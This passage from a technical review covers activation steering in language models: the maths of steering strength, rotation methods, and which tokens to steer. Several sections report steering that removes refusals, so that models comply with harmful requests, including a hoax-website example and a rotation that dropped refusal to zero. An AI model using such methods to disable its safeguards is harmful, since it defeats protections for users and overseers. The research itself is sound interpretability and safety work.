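A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. In one example from the paper, the vocabulary consists of lower-case, capital and Greek letters, and each kind of letter is a concept. Each context contains only one kind of letter, but the next letter may be of another kind. Each token has one probability after all contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in the training data.

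The steering vector v is the difference in means between contexts with the target concept and equally many without it. Its effect on a token z depends on one number, which they call the token's log-odds:

M(z) = average of ln p(z | context with the concept) − average of ln p(z | context without it)

If a token has probability 0.10 after every context with the concept and 0.01 after every context without it, its M is ln 10, or about 2.3. Under the paper's assumptions, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

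Steering adds αM(z) to the token's logit, for three reasons:

1. Because training is perfect, the logit of z after a context equals ln p(z | context) plus a constant that is the same for every token.
2. Multiplying by W preserves sums, so W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv. The vector Wv contains the average logits after contexts with the concept minus the average logits after contexts without it.
3. By the first step, the entry of Wv for z is therefore M(z) plus a constant.

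Softmax ignores any constant that all tokens share, which leaves

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each unit of α multiplies the weight of a token with M = ln 10 by 10, before the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

In this model, if all the negative examples come from the opposite concept, α = 1 turns the probabilities after a context with the opposite concept into exactly those after a context with the target concept. Any larger α goes beyond what the model learned from its training data.

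### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a context has three possible next tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. A and B belong to the target concept and have log-odds of 2 and 1, while C does not and has log-odds of −1. At α = 1 the three weights are 0.05e² = 0.369, 0.15e = 0.408 and 0.80/e = 0.294. Dividing each by their sum, 1.07, gives the probabilities in the third row.

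| α | A | B | C | A and B together | Added cross-entropy | 0.42α² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 2.47 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 4.80 | 3.81 |

The added cross-entropy shows how much worse the steered model predicts text in which A, B and C still follow at their original rates.

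### Why most tokens rise and then fall

B is a target token, yet steering towards the concept eventually makes it less likely. The rate at which a token's probability changes is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) (M(z) − m(α))

where m(α) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains as long as its own log-odds are above this average. The average itself keeps rising, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high log-odds. In the example it goes from −0.55 without steering to 0.80 at α = 1 and 1.64 at α = 2. It passes B's value of 1 at α ≈ 1.16, where B peaks at 0.39.

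As α increases, A's probability keeps rising because no token has higher log-odds, and C's keeps falling because it has the lowest. The probability of every token in between rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak always comes at a lower α, possibly a negative one, for tokens outside the concept than for target tokens.

A range of α may therefore be useful because it makes the concept's tokens more likely relative to other tokens while still spreading probability across them. Above that range, nearly all the probability falls on one or a few tokens and the text becomes repetitive. The peaks also occur at different values of α in different contexts, which is a reason to adapt α to the input.

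### Why the concept grows along an S-shaped curve

The total probability F of the target tokens always increases with the steering strength α, even though the probability of a single target token can rise and then fall. As α increases, ln(F/(1 − F)) changes at a rate equal to the average log-odds inside the concept minus the average outside it. This difference is always positive, which is why F increases. The difference also stays within fixed limits, so F roughly follows the S shape of a logistic curve. In the example, F is 0.03, 0.20, 0.73, 0.97 and 0.998 at α = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

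The flat start of the curve helps explain why weak steering can seem to do nothing. If steering raises the combined probability of a concept's tokens from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, they become ten times as likely, but a 300-word answer will usually contain none of them.

Steering can also change the probability of other concepts. If a concept's tokens all have log-odds between the highest and lowest values, its probability approaches zero as α becomes very large in either direction. Park and colleagues had earlier predicted that steering would not affect other concepts, but they assumed that different concepts have perpendicular directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that in real models steering can either change other concepts or leave them unchanged, depending on how much the directions overlap.

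### Why weak steering costs little

Near α = 0, the added cross-entropy is approximately

½ Var(M) α²

Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. It is 0.85 in the example, which gives the 0.42α² in the table. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and a small step in either direction from a minimum raises the loss very little.

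The concept's share, by contrast, at first grows roughly in proportion to α. Weak steering therefore adds little loss for the effect it has. In the example, going from α = 0 to α = 0.5 raises the concept's share by 24 percentage points and the loss by 0.13. Going from α = 2 to α = 3 raises the share by less than three points and the loss by 2.3.

The rule is accurate only for small α. At α = 1, it predicts an added loss of 0.42, but the true value is 0.62. Extrapolating from the loss measured at a small α would underestimate the damage at this strength.

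### What happens at very large strengths

In the simplified model, the loss keeps growing as α increases. Real transformers behave differently because they normalize the state. The final logits of a steered transformer are

y(α) = W · normalize(h + αv + R(α))

Here R(α) is everything that the layers above the edit write into the residual stream. Each block in those layers receives a normalized input, so its output stays bounded as α grows. The term αv keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger than h and R(α). The logits then approach W · normalize(v), which does not depend on the prompt.

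The states (4, 2) and (5, 5) from the earlier two-dimensional example show this. Their directions are 18 degrees apart. Adding 100 times v = (3, 4) turns them into (304, 402) and (305, 405), which are only about a tenth of a degree apart and nearly identical after normalization.

If the program steers every new token this strongly, the model gives each possible next token the same probability at every step, regardless of the prompt and what it has written so far. Always choosing the most likely token then repeats one token endlessly, and sampling produces a random list of words. This would explain why strongly steered models repeat words associated with the steering direction, as Braun and colleagues found with their summaries. The added cross-entropy also levels off, because the output can't depend any less on the prompt.

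### How well real models fit the theory

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models: a one-layer GPT that they trained themselves, three sizes of GPT-2, two Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, medicine and coding. Each vector normally came from 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it. The team measured three things:

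- To track individual tokens, they plotted the eight that were most likely at α = 200.
- To measure the concept, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present.
- To measure the damage, they computed cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

The cross-entropy results fit the predictions best. In every model, the loss formed a U around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. The probabilities of most plotted tokens also rose and then fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. This remained true when the vectors came from only ten pairs of texts, and when steering was applied only to the last token. However, the plotted tokens were chosen by their probability at α = 200, which leaves out any whose probability peaked early and then fell almost to zero, so the plots show only part of the predicted pattern.

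At α = 200, the most likely tokens were mostly words related to the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The tokens for lying, such as "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", were less clearly related.

The predicted S-shaped growth of the concept was less reliable, though it held more often than not, according to the paper. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent in Llama 2. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and fewer of the favoured tokens were related to the concept.

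In some cases the concept's frequency rose, dipped and rose again. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, a judging error partly explained this pattern. At moderate strengths the model wrote words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the false early rise. In other cases punctuation was the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated before the concept's words became the most likely.

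The judge was usually instructed to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. The S-shaped curves therefore show how often words related to the concept appear, and the text may already be useless near the top.

### Which assumptions real models break

Real concepts rarely correspond to separate sets of tokens. Refusals and lies use mostly ordinary words, and one text can express several concepts at once. This may be why joy, which has its own vocabulary, fits the theory better than lying.

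Real models also have layers between the edit and the output, so the simplified model is closest to steering at the last layer. With steering at that layer, the tokens that dominated at large α did have the most extreme log-odds, but with steering at intermediate layers they generally did not. Later layers can change the effect of steering into something other than a fixed increase in the scores of certain words, and the theory does not describe how.

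The assumption of perfect training matters most for the paper's conclusion that steering necessarily harms performance. The loss is at its minimum only for text that resembles the training data. On other text, weak steering could improve prediction. For example, a vector for medicine might help a general model predict medical notes. The measurements used general web text, where steering increased the loss in every model. This result doesn't rule out gains on a particular task, such as the higher truthfulness scores that Li and colleagues reported.

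The theory can narrow the search for the best α in a real model, but it can't give the value itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the text clearly degenerates, for example because it no longer depends on the prompt, and then searching only below it. The best strength in that range is the one that makes the concept appear most in the text while keeping the added loss under a chosen limit.

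### Why a strength from one model fails in another

The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of the steering vector and the hidden state. For example, when Taimeskhanov and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, they selected tokens at α = 2,000 instead of 200.

Some researchers leave their vectors at their original length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does this so that α = 1 moves a state by the distance between the two averages in the training data. That distance is a clear unit for any one vector, but it varies with the behaviour, layer and model. Raj, like Panickssery and colleagues, gives the vectors for all behaviours at a given layer the same length, which makes α comparable between behaviours but not between layers.

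The ratio η, which Raj reports alongside α, compares the push with the average length of the hidden states. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds a similar ratio into the edit itself:

h ← h + α‖h‖u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the current state and u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so α = 0.2 always means a push one fifth as long as the state. The paper uses this formula to compare four ways of computing a vector in three models, trying α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also sets the strength as a fraction of the state's length, to compare models of different sizes. It notes that without this scaling, the size of the push depends unpredictably on both the vector and the model.

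With this scaling, a given α turns all states that are perpendicular to u by the same angle, whatever their length. If a state already points partly along u, the size of the turn also depends on the angle between the state and u.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model towards emotions such as fear, argues against this unit. At the layers it steers, the hidden states have average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. A steering vector scaled to the length of the hidden state would be about seven times as large as any contrast in the data, and the paper predicts that it would produce degenerate text.

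The unit is still valid, but this is a good reason not to start at α = 1. In that model, an α of about 0.14 would move the state by the distance between the two averages. A search in steps of 0.1 would jump from 0.7 to 1.4 times that distance and might miss the useful range. Recording both lengths lets a user convert between the units and choose sensible steps.

A relative strength from another model is a better starting point than a raw α, but the user still has to test it, because the scaling removes only differences in size.

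### Turning the state without lengthening it

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of the hidden state. A perpendicular vector half as long as the state turns the state by 27 degrees and lengthens it by 12 per cent. A perpendicular vector as long as the state turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41 per cent.

Some researchers keep the length fixed because they assume that it carries no information about the concept. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this assumption in seven models and found that the models represent concepts mainly through the state's direction, but that its length still affects the stability of steering and what happens in later layers. Length probably matters because those layers add their own outputs to the state, and the same outputs have less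 effect on a longer state. Aparin and Gaintseva recommend separate settings for direction and length, since α changes both at once.

*Angular Steering* rotates the state, which keeps its length fixed. After each normalization step, the method computes the difference between the mean states for harmful and harmless requests. The difference vector most similar to all the others, scaled to length 1, becomes the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the direction along which these vectors vary most, after removing the part that lies along b₁. The two axes define a plane that is the same for every input and layer.

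For a state h, let c₁ = h·b₁ and c₂ = h·b₂ be its components in the plane, and let r = √(c₁² + c₂²). The edit is

h ← h − (c₁b₁ + c₂b₂) + r (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

It replaces the part of h that lies in the plane with one of the same length at angle θ. If c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 4, that length is r = 5. Setting θ = 0° changes the components to 5 and 0, and setting θ = 90° changes them to 0 and 5. If the rest of the state has length 12, the whole state has length 13 before and after.

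The program applies this edit to the normalized input of every attention and feed-forward block. The residual stream changes only through the blocks' outputs, so no added vector carries forward to later layers. An adaptive version rotates a state only if its component along b₁ is positive, which here means the state leans towards refusal.

Methods of this kind existed before *Angular Steering*. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) lists Householder pseudo-rotation, from 2024, as one of the earliest. That method needs a trained probe and a small network to carry out the turn. The more recent COAST does not confine the change to a plane, and chooses the turn expected to disturb other features least.

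### Addition as a limited rotation

If the model normalizes the state immediately after an addition, the result is the same as a rotation. Suppose h has length 10 and is perpendicular to the unit direction u. Adding αu reduces the angle between the state and u from 90 degrees to 63 at α = 5, 45 at α = 10, 27 at α = 20 and 14 at α = 40. At large α, each doubling turns the state less than the one before, and the angle never reaches zero.

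Ablation always leaves the state at 90 degrees to u. Both edits therefore move the state within the plane containing h and u, and *Angular Steering* treats them as special cases of rotation. The match is only approximate when the edit is to the residual stream, because the longer state also affects what later layers contribute.

The paper compared tuned addition with rotation in this plane. The two methods changed refusal by almost exactly the same amount in all six models, so rotation gave no more control. But a good angle was easier to find than a good strength for addition, because angles have a limited range.

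### Does rotation keep the text coherent?

The choice of plane strongly affected the text. *Angular Steering* compared its fixed plane with the plane through h and u, using the adaptive version at 10-degree intervals. It then used the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered answers.

| Model | No steering | Fixed plane, highest | Plane through h, highest | Fixed plane, average change per step | Plane through h, average change per step |
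|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 | 0.12 | 6.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 | 0.06 | 2.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 | 0.89 | 2.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 | 0.82 | 12.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 | 0.02 | 4.84 |

The difference is better explained by how much of the state each rotation changes than by length alone, since rotation preserves the state's length in either plane. The plane through h contains the whole state, so turning it to 0 degrees replaces all of it with the steering direction. This discards the information from the prompt, which addition also comes close to doing at very large α. The fixed plane contains only part of the state, and the rotation leaves the rest unchanged.

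Benchmark scores support this explanation. Rotation in the plane through h lowered them sharply at most angles, but they returned to about normal near 90 degrees, where the rotation amounts to ablation.

The fixed plane does not guarantee coherent text either. Without the adaptive rule, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B often wrote incoherently over a wide range of angles, and refusal phrases appeared in other languages. Even with the rule, Qwen2.5 3B's benchmark scores dropped between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper suggests that the plane also contains unrelated features, particularly in small models.

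### Rotating only at selected layers

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) tried to prevent these collapses by rotating at fewer layers. At each layer, they project each example group's average state onto the steering direction, and they steer only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs. They also rotate every state by the same amount instead of turning every state to the same angle. If two states lie at 20 and 200 degrees in the plane, turning both to 90 degrees removes the difference between their angles, while rotating both by 90 degrees puts them at 110 and 290 degrees, still opposite each other.

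The repetition score is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones. The table gives the average score over all angles, and lower is better.

| Model | Angular Steering | Adaptive version | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
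| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Selective Steering caused less repetition in most models, though not in Llama 3.1 8B. It also preserved other abilities better in the models that were hardest to steer. Gemma 2 2B scored 70 per cent on 100 arithmetic word problems without steering. At the angle that changed refusal most for each method, it scored 69 per cent with Selective Steering and 8 per cent with the adaptive version.

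The two papers report conflicting results for Gemma 2 9B. In *Angular Steering*, the model's perplexity hardly changed at any angle under the adaptive version, while Dang and Ngo found that about half of its four-word sequences were repeats. The results may differ because perplexity can stay low on repetitive text, or because the two teams implemented the method differently.

Dang and Ngo attribute much of their improvement to preserving the length of the state, and mistakenly claim that the formula in *Angular Steering* changes it. They show that the formula can change a state when θ = 0°, and conclude from this that its length must have changed. But in the example above, the edit turns components of 3 and 4 into 5 and 0, a different state of the same length.

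Their experiment on this point doesn't support the claim either. They applied both formulas at the same layers with the same θ, which they had chosen because it worked best for their own formula. In Qwen2.5 3B, the model still refused 98 per cent of harmful requests with the older formula and none with theirs. But θ is the angle a state is rotated to in the older formula, and the angle added to its current one in the newer formula. If θ is 200 degrees, a state at 53 degrees ends up at 200 degrees with the older formula and at 253 with the newer one. A fair test would have searched for the best θ for each formula.

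The choice of layers has better support, because Dang and Ngo also compared several selections using their own formula for all of them. In Qwen2.5 3B, rotating at the early half of the layers, the late half or a random half hardly reduced refusal. Rotating at every layer did reduce it, but often damaged the text. They again used the angle that worked best for their own selection, so the other selections might have done better at different angles.

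### Why the angle still needs tuning

Keeping the length fixed replaces α with an angle, and the model's behaviour depends on that angle as it does on α. In one example in *Angular Steering*, Qwen2.5 7B refused a request to create a hoax website at 20 degrees, complied at 200 degrees, and offered accurate information instead at 300 degrees. Most models that Dang and Ngo tested were most compliant between 180 and 270 degrees, but the Gemma 2 models had two peaks.

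The best angle can't simply be copied from another model, because each model has its own plane. The sign of the second axis is also arbitrary, because it comes from principal component analysis. Reversing it turns 90 degrees into 270 without changing the model.

The plane must also suit the behaviour. With a random plane, the adaptive version had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models at any angle. Searching the full circle at 10-degree intervals requires testing 36 settings.

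## Choosing which tokens to steer and for how long

Steering usually adds the vector at every generated token, so a 300-token answer gets 300 edits. A user can also steer the whole prompt, only its last token, the first few tokens of the answer, or selected positions such as paragraph breaks. A common explanation for the instability of steering is that repeated edits cause it. If this is right, brief steering should do less damage and work at a wider range of strengths.

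### The compounding explanation

Belitsky and colleagues describe two ways an edit spreads. It changes what all later layers compute for the same token, and it affects later tokens, which attend to the altered states. When the program edits again at the next step, it changes activations that earlier edits have already affected. Small changes can then compound into "oversteering", which degrades the text. On this view, a strength that is harmless at one token can ruin an answer several hundred tokens long.

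The explanation is plausible, but Belitsky and colleagues don't test it directly. They cite earlier papers as evidence that steering is sensitive to layer and strength, and they examine this sensitivity in a small model. The sensitivity doesn't show that repetition is the cause, because a single edit can be just as hard to tune. Subramani and colleagues added their sentiment vector only once, at the first token, and the strength it needed still varied between sentences.

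### What one decoding step leaves for the next

Each new token starts with a fresh residual stream built from its own embedding. When steering at one layer, the program adds αv to that stream once, so the 300th token gets the same push as the first. Edits to earlier tokens can affect a new token only through the key-value cache and the text already written. When the program steers at several layers, the additions do accumulate, because they all go into the same token's stream.

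The effect of steering through the cache is limited because attention averages the stored values, with weights that sum to one. Suppose steering shifts the stored value of every generated token by the same amount d, the prompt has 100 unsteered tokens, and attention spreads evenly over all tokens. After 10 generated tokens, the attention output for a new token shifts by 10d/110, or about 0.09d. After 100 it shifts by 0.5d, and after 900 by 0.9d. The shift grows with the length of the answer but never exceeds d. Real attention is uneven, and steering also changes the keys, which can draw attention towards the steered tokens, but the output is still a weighted average.

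The information a token receives through attention at one layer changes the keys and values computed for it at the next, so the effect of steering can build up through the layers above the edit. The number of layers limits this build-up, however long the answer is. The effect can also keep building up through the text as the answer gets longer, because each sampled token is fed back into the first layer and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

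This is another way for damage to grow with length. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that steering causes a serious error at one token in 1,000 and that the text never recovers from one. A 300-token answer then has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of avoiding such an error. If a higher strength raises the error rate to one in 100, the chance falls to 5 per cent. In this example, long answers go from mostly intact to mostly ruined over a fairly small range of strengths, even though the push on each token does not accumulate. The same mechanism would also explain why strong steering can leave one-letter benchmark answers intact while ruining free text.

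### Which positions tolerate a strong push

If repeated edits during decoding were the main problem, a model should tolerate a much stronger push at one token than at every generated token. Gao and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, list the largest usable strengths by position. For Gemma, they are:

- 50 at the last prompt token
- 50 at all output tokens
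- 5 at all prompt tokens
- 3 at all tokens

Steering hundreds of output tokens has the same limit as steering one token, but steering the whole prompt lowers the limit tenfold. One possible reason is that the prompt's states hold the request itself, and the model has to read them at every step. The limits are round numbers, which suggests a coarse search, so the two limits of 50 may not be exactly equal. Still, the large difference is between prompt and output, which the compounding explanation would not have predicted.

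### How much damage passes through the cache

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the effect of the cache separately from the effect of the text. The experiments used reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and often stop to check their work. The steering vector pushes the model to continue the solution instead of starting another check. To build it, Vitenko used two networks, one that turns hidden states into written explanations and one that turns explanations back into hidden states. Vitenko changed the prediction at the end of an explanation from doubt to continuation, converted both versions back into hidden states, and used the difference between them as the steering vector.

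The program adds this vector only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3 to 5 per cent of tokens. The addition is large, with the same norm as the hidden state. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, steering cut the number of tokens Qwen3 1.7B generated by 46 per cent and lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

To isolate the cache's effect, Vitenko took 789 steered answers, totalling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. The text was identical in both runs, so any difference in a token's probability came from the edits. At tokens directly after a steered break, the probability typically changed by a factor of 793. At all other tokens, the edits could act only through the cache, and the typical ratio between the two runs' probabilities was 1.00. For 99.1 per cent of these tokens, the probability changed by no more than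 about a fifth.

The remaining 0.9 per cent is roughly 20 tokens per answer, so the cache does some harm, but the effect is small for a push that would turn a perpendicular state by 45 degrees.

In a separate test on 120 questions, the edits did not wear off or visibly build up over the course of an answer. Without steering, 16 per cent of the first five paragraphs began with a sign of doubt such as "Wait", and around 40 per cent or more of later paragraphs did. With steering, the share stayed at or below 0.5 per cent up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition did not increase. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, had little effect.

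These results cover sparse steering, and Vitenko suggests that the gaps between edits may keep the edits from adding up. The paper cites work by Kang and colleagues in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. That result alone doesn't show whether the cache or the text caused the incoherence, since both carry over from turn to turn. Running the same comparison on a model steered at every token would distinguish their effects.

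Sparse steering still requires tuning the strength of the push, because too strong a push can break the text. The largest model in the study, Qwen3 235B, normally received a push 1.5 times as long as its hidden state. When the push was twice as long as the state, the model hit the token limit in 39 per cent of its attempts at competition problems. The smallest model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts even when the push was only as long as its hidden state.

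### How much damage passes through the text

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B continued Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a storm for thousands of rounds. In each round, the model read the most recent passages, including its own output, and wrote 150 more tokens. A steering vector pointing from stormy passages to calm ones, added at every decoding step, controlled how violent the weather became.

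The text often degenerated, drifting to other stories, breaking down into repeated words, or turning into the stock replies of a chat assistant. To find out how far bad text leads to more bad text, Wei and colleagues collected windows of ten passages with different numbers of degenerate ones and let the model write the next passage without steering. A judge model rated 82 per cent of the continuations as clean after ten clean passages, but only 28 per cent after ten degenerate ones.

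No vector was active when the model wrote these continuations, so the text in the context is a likely cause of the difference, although the windows came from real runs and may have differed in other ways. The figures probably overstate the damage to the model's writing ability, because the judge also counted departures from Conrad's story as degenerate. A model that faithfully continues a passage about two other characters will depart from that story too.

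The text often went wrong even without steering. In the main set of runs, the judge flagged 50 per cent of passages without steering, 65 per cent with ordinary steering, and 58 per cent with a second method. The second method generates several candidates with different layers and strengths and keeps the one closest to the intended weather. Steering seems to worsen a problem that a model already has when it reads its own output.

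Wei and colleagues then tried to repair the text. Steering away from degeneration at every step did no better than doing nothing. Using a probe to detect degenerate passages and then regenerating them raised the share of clean continuations after contaminated contexts by 15 per cent. In long runs with 100 earlier passages in the model's context, rejecting flagged candidates cut the number of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three, even over 8,464 steps. Rejection also weakened control, lowering the correlation between intended and measured weather from 0.96 to 0.79. Adding steering to rejection did not improve the results further.

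For long outputs, keeping bad text out of the context may therefore help more than searching for a slightly better α. The combined evidence supports a revised compounding explanation, in which damage grows mainly because the model continues its own damaged text. This evidence is incomplete because the two studies used different models and only one measured the cache.

### Steering only the beginning of the answer

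If the text carries so much of the effect, steering the first few tokens may be enough, since everything later builds on them. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this idea under the name Prefix Steering. The program starts at the last prompt token and stops after k tokens:

strength at token t = c₀ if t < k, otherwise 0

Here t = 0 is the last prompt token and c₀ is a constant. With k = 1, the program edits only that token and then generates normally. In one example, this made the model begin its reply to a request for drug synthesis with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal without further steering.

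The experiments cover Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. Each vector is a difference in means, read at the last prompt token. Zhu and Zhu applied it by plain addition and with COAST, the method that turns the state to a chosen angle while disturbing other features as little as possible. There were five tasks:

- Safety, which means giving no harmful help in response to harmful requests
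- Positive sentiment, starting from negative inputs
- Politeness, starting from impolite inputs
- Ending the solution to a mathematics problem with the answer in a box
- Ending the solution with the answer in plain text

Zhu and Zhu used a judge model to check whether each response showed the target behaviour. They measured damage by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and on the mathematics problems for the two formatting tasks. They searched nine layers from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through each model, using 50 examples. Among the settings that kept at least 80 per cent of the unsteered accuracy, they chose the one with the strongest control.

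Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and it usually preserved more accuracy. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one, but with somewhat lower accuracy. Steering every token gave the strongest control in some cases. In OLMo 3 7B, lengthening the span beyond a short prefix made the model only modestly safer and further reduced its accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Raising the strength partly made up for a shorter span. When every token was steered, raising the strength added little safety and did substantial damage.

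The formatting tasks are the strongest evidence that an early edit can have a late effect. The model had up to 4,096 tokens to solve the problem and give its answer, so the required format came long after the steering had stopped. The early edit must have changed something that lasted, either the cache or the way the solution began. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between the two. One could test this by giving an unsteered model the opening words of a steered answer and checking whether its answer ends in the same format.

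### Reasons for caution about brief steering

The strength search may have disadvantaged steering at every token. For plain addition, Zhu and Zhu tried pushes of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the hidden states. A perpendicular push of these sizes turns a state of average length by about 0.6, 6, 45 and 84 degrees. The best strength for steering every token could easily produce a turn between 6 and 45 degrees, a range in which the search tried no values. The COAST results partly weaken this objection, because the target angles were only 20 degrees apart and steering only a short prefix generally worked well there too.

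All the vectors came from the last prompt token, where Prefix Steering begins, and this may also favour short prefixes. Steering every token applies the same vector to states in the middle of sentences, where it may fit less well. Vectors averaged over whole responses might narrow the gap between steering a short prefix and steering every token.

The choice of tasks also matters, because some behaviours depend mostly on how a response begins. A refusal usually depends on the first few words, and a polite or cheerful opening tends to set the tone for the rest. A behaviour that has to appear at several separate points could need repeated steering. Zhu and Zhu recommend testing on longer texts and on tasks that require such repeated behaviour.

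### Stopping abruptly or fading out

Gradually reducing the strength might keep more control than stopping abruptly. Zhu and Zhu compared several schedules in OLMo 3 7B, including two older methods that recalculate the strength at each token. Dynamic Activation Composition (2024) first tests the effect of steering, then steers more strongly where it changes the next-token probabilities more. Adaptive Activation Steering (2025) steers more strongly when a probe detects less of the target concept in the current state.

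| Schedule | Strength at token t |
|---|---|
| Prefix Steering | c₀ for the first k tokens, then 0 |
| Every token | c₀ throughout |
| Linear decay | c₀(1 − t/K) until token K, then 0 |
| Exponential decay | c₀e^(−t/128) |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Effect of the test push on the probabilities, at most 2 |
| Adaptive Activation Steering | 12 × (1 − probe score) |

No schedule was consistently better than a short prefix on both control and accuracy. Several gave stronger control in some settings, while steering a single token generally preserved the most accuracy. The exponential schedule fades slowly, keeping 96 per cent of its initial strength after five tokens and 37 per cent after 128. Its total steering over a long answer equals about 128 tokens at full strength. This makes it closer to continuous steering than to a five-token prefix, so the comparison does not show how a much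 faster decay would perform.

Prefix Steering is also simpler to run. Dynamic Activation Composition needs extra passes through the model to set each strength, and Adaptive Activation Steering needs a trained probe.

### How one steered token can act like a prompt

Zhu and Zhu explain the lasting effect by comparing steering with prompting. An extra instruction at the end of a prompt works because later tokens attend to it. They show that, under certain conditions, editing an existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a new one.

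Attention gives each token a weight, scales the weights to sum to one, and uses them to average the tokens' values. Suppose that, before scaling, the last token of the original prompt has weight 2 and value 1, and an added instruction token has weight 1 and value 4. Together they contribute a weight of 3 and a weighted value of 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6. A single token with weight 3 and value 2 contributes the same. To match this without the instruction token, the steering vector has to change the last prompt token's key so that its weight becomes 3, and also change its value to 2. Such a vector exists if some direction changes the weight without changing the value.

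The match is exact only for some queries. A later token with a different query might give the two original tokens equal weights, which makes their average value 2.5 instead of 2. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most proportional to how far the query is from those that match. They also show that longer instructions and more steered tokens can make the match harder to keep. In OLMo 3 7B, the measured error tended to grow with both. So adding the same vector at more tokens doesn't necessarily bring the effect of steering closer to that of an instruction.

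The proof covers attention at one layer with all other states held fixed. In a full model, an edit at one layer changes the states at the next, so the proof makes a lasting effect plausible but doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent. The vector in the proof also depends on the particular prompt. For safety in OLMo 3 7B, this vector pointed partly in the same direction as the difference in means.

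A related result shows how strength trades against the number of tokens. Steering a set S of tokens at strength λ has roughly the same effect on an attention head as steering only token j at strength

β = λ (Σ aᵢ) / aⱼ

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. If five tokens get equal attention, steering all of them at 0.1 corresponds to steering one at 0.5. With 128 tokens, one token would need a strength of 12.8. When Zhu and Zhu compared a single steered token with 128 tokens steered at 0.1, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of those they tried.

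A strength tuned for steering every token is therefore probably too weak for steering one token, so a search for brief steering should include larger values. However, real models normalize a state before computing its key and value, which the formula leaves out, so increasing the steering strength on one token eventually has no further effect. This may also make steering a single token safer, since one token can distort the average only so much while the others stay intact.

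Zhu and Zhu don't recommend using the matching strength, because a perfect imitation of continuous steering could also reproduce its damage. They instead choose the strength by measuring behaviour and accuracy.

### When the edit has to come at a particular word

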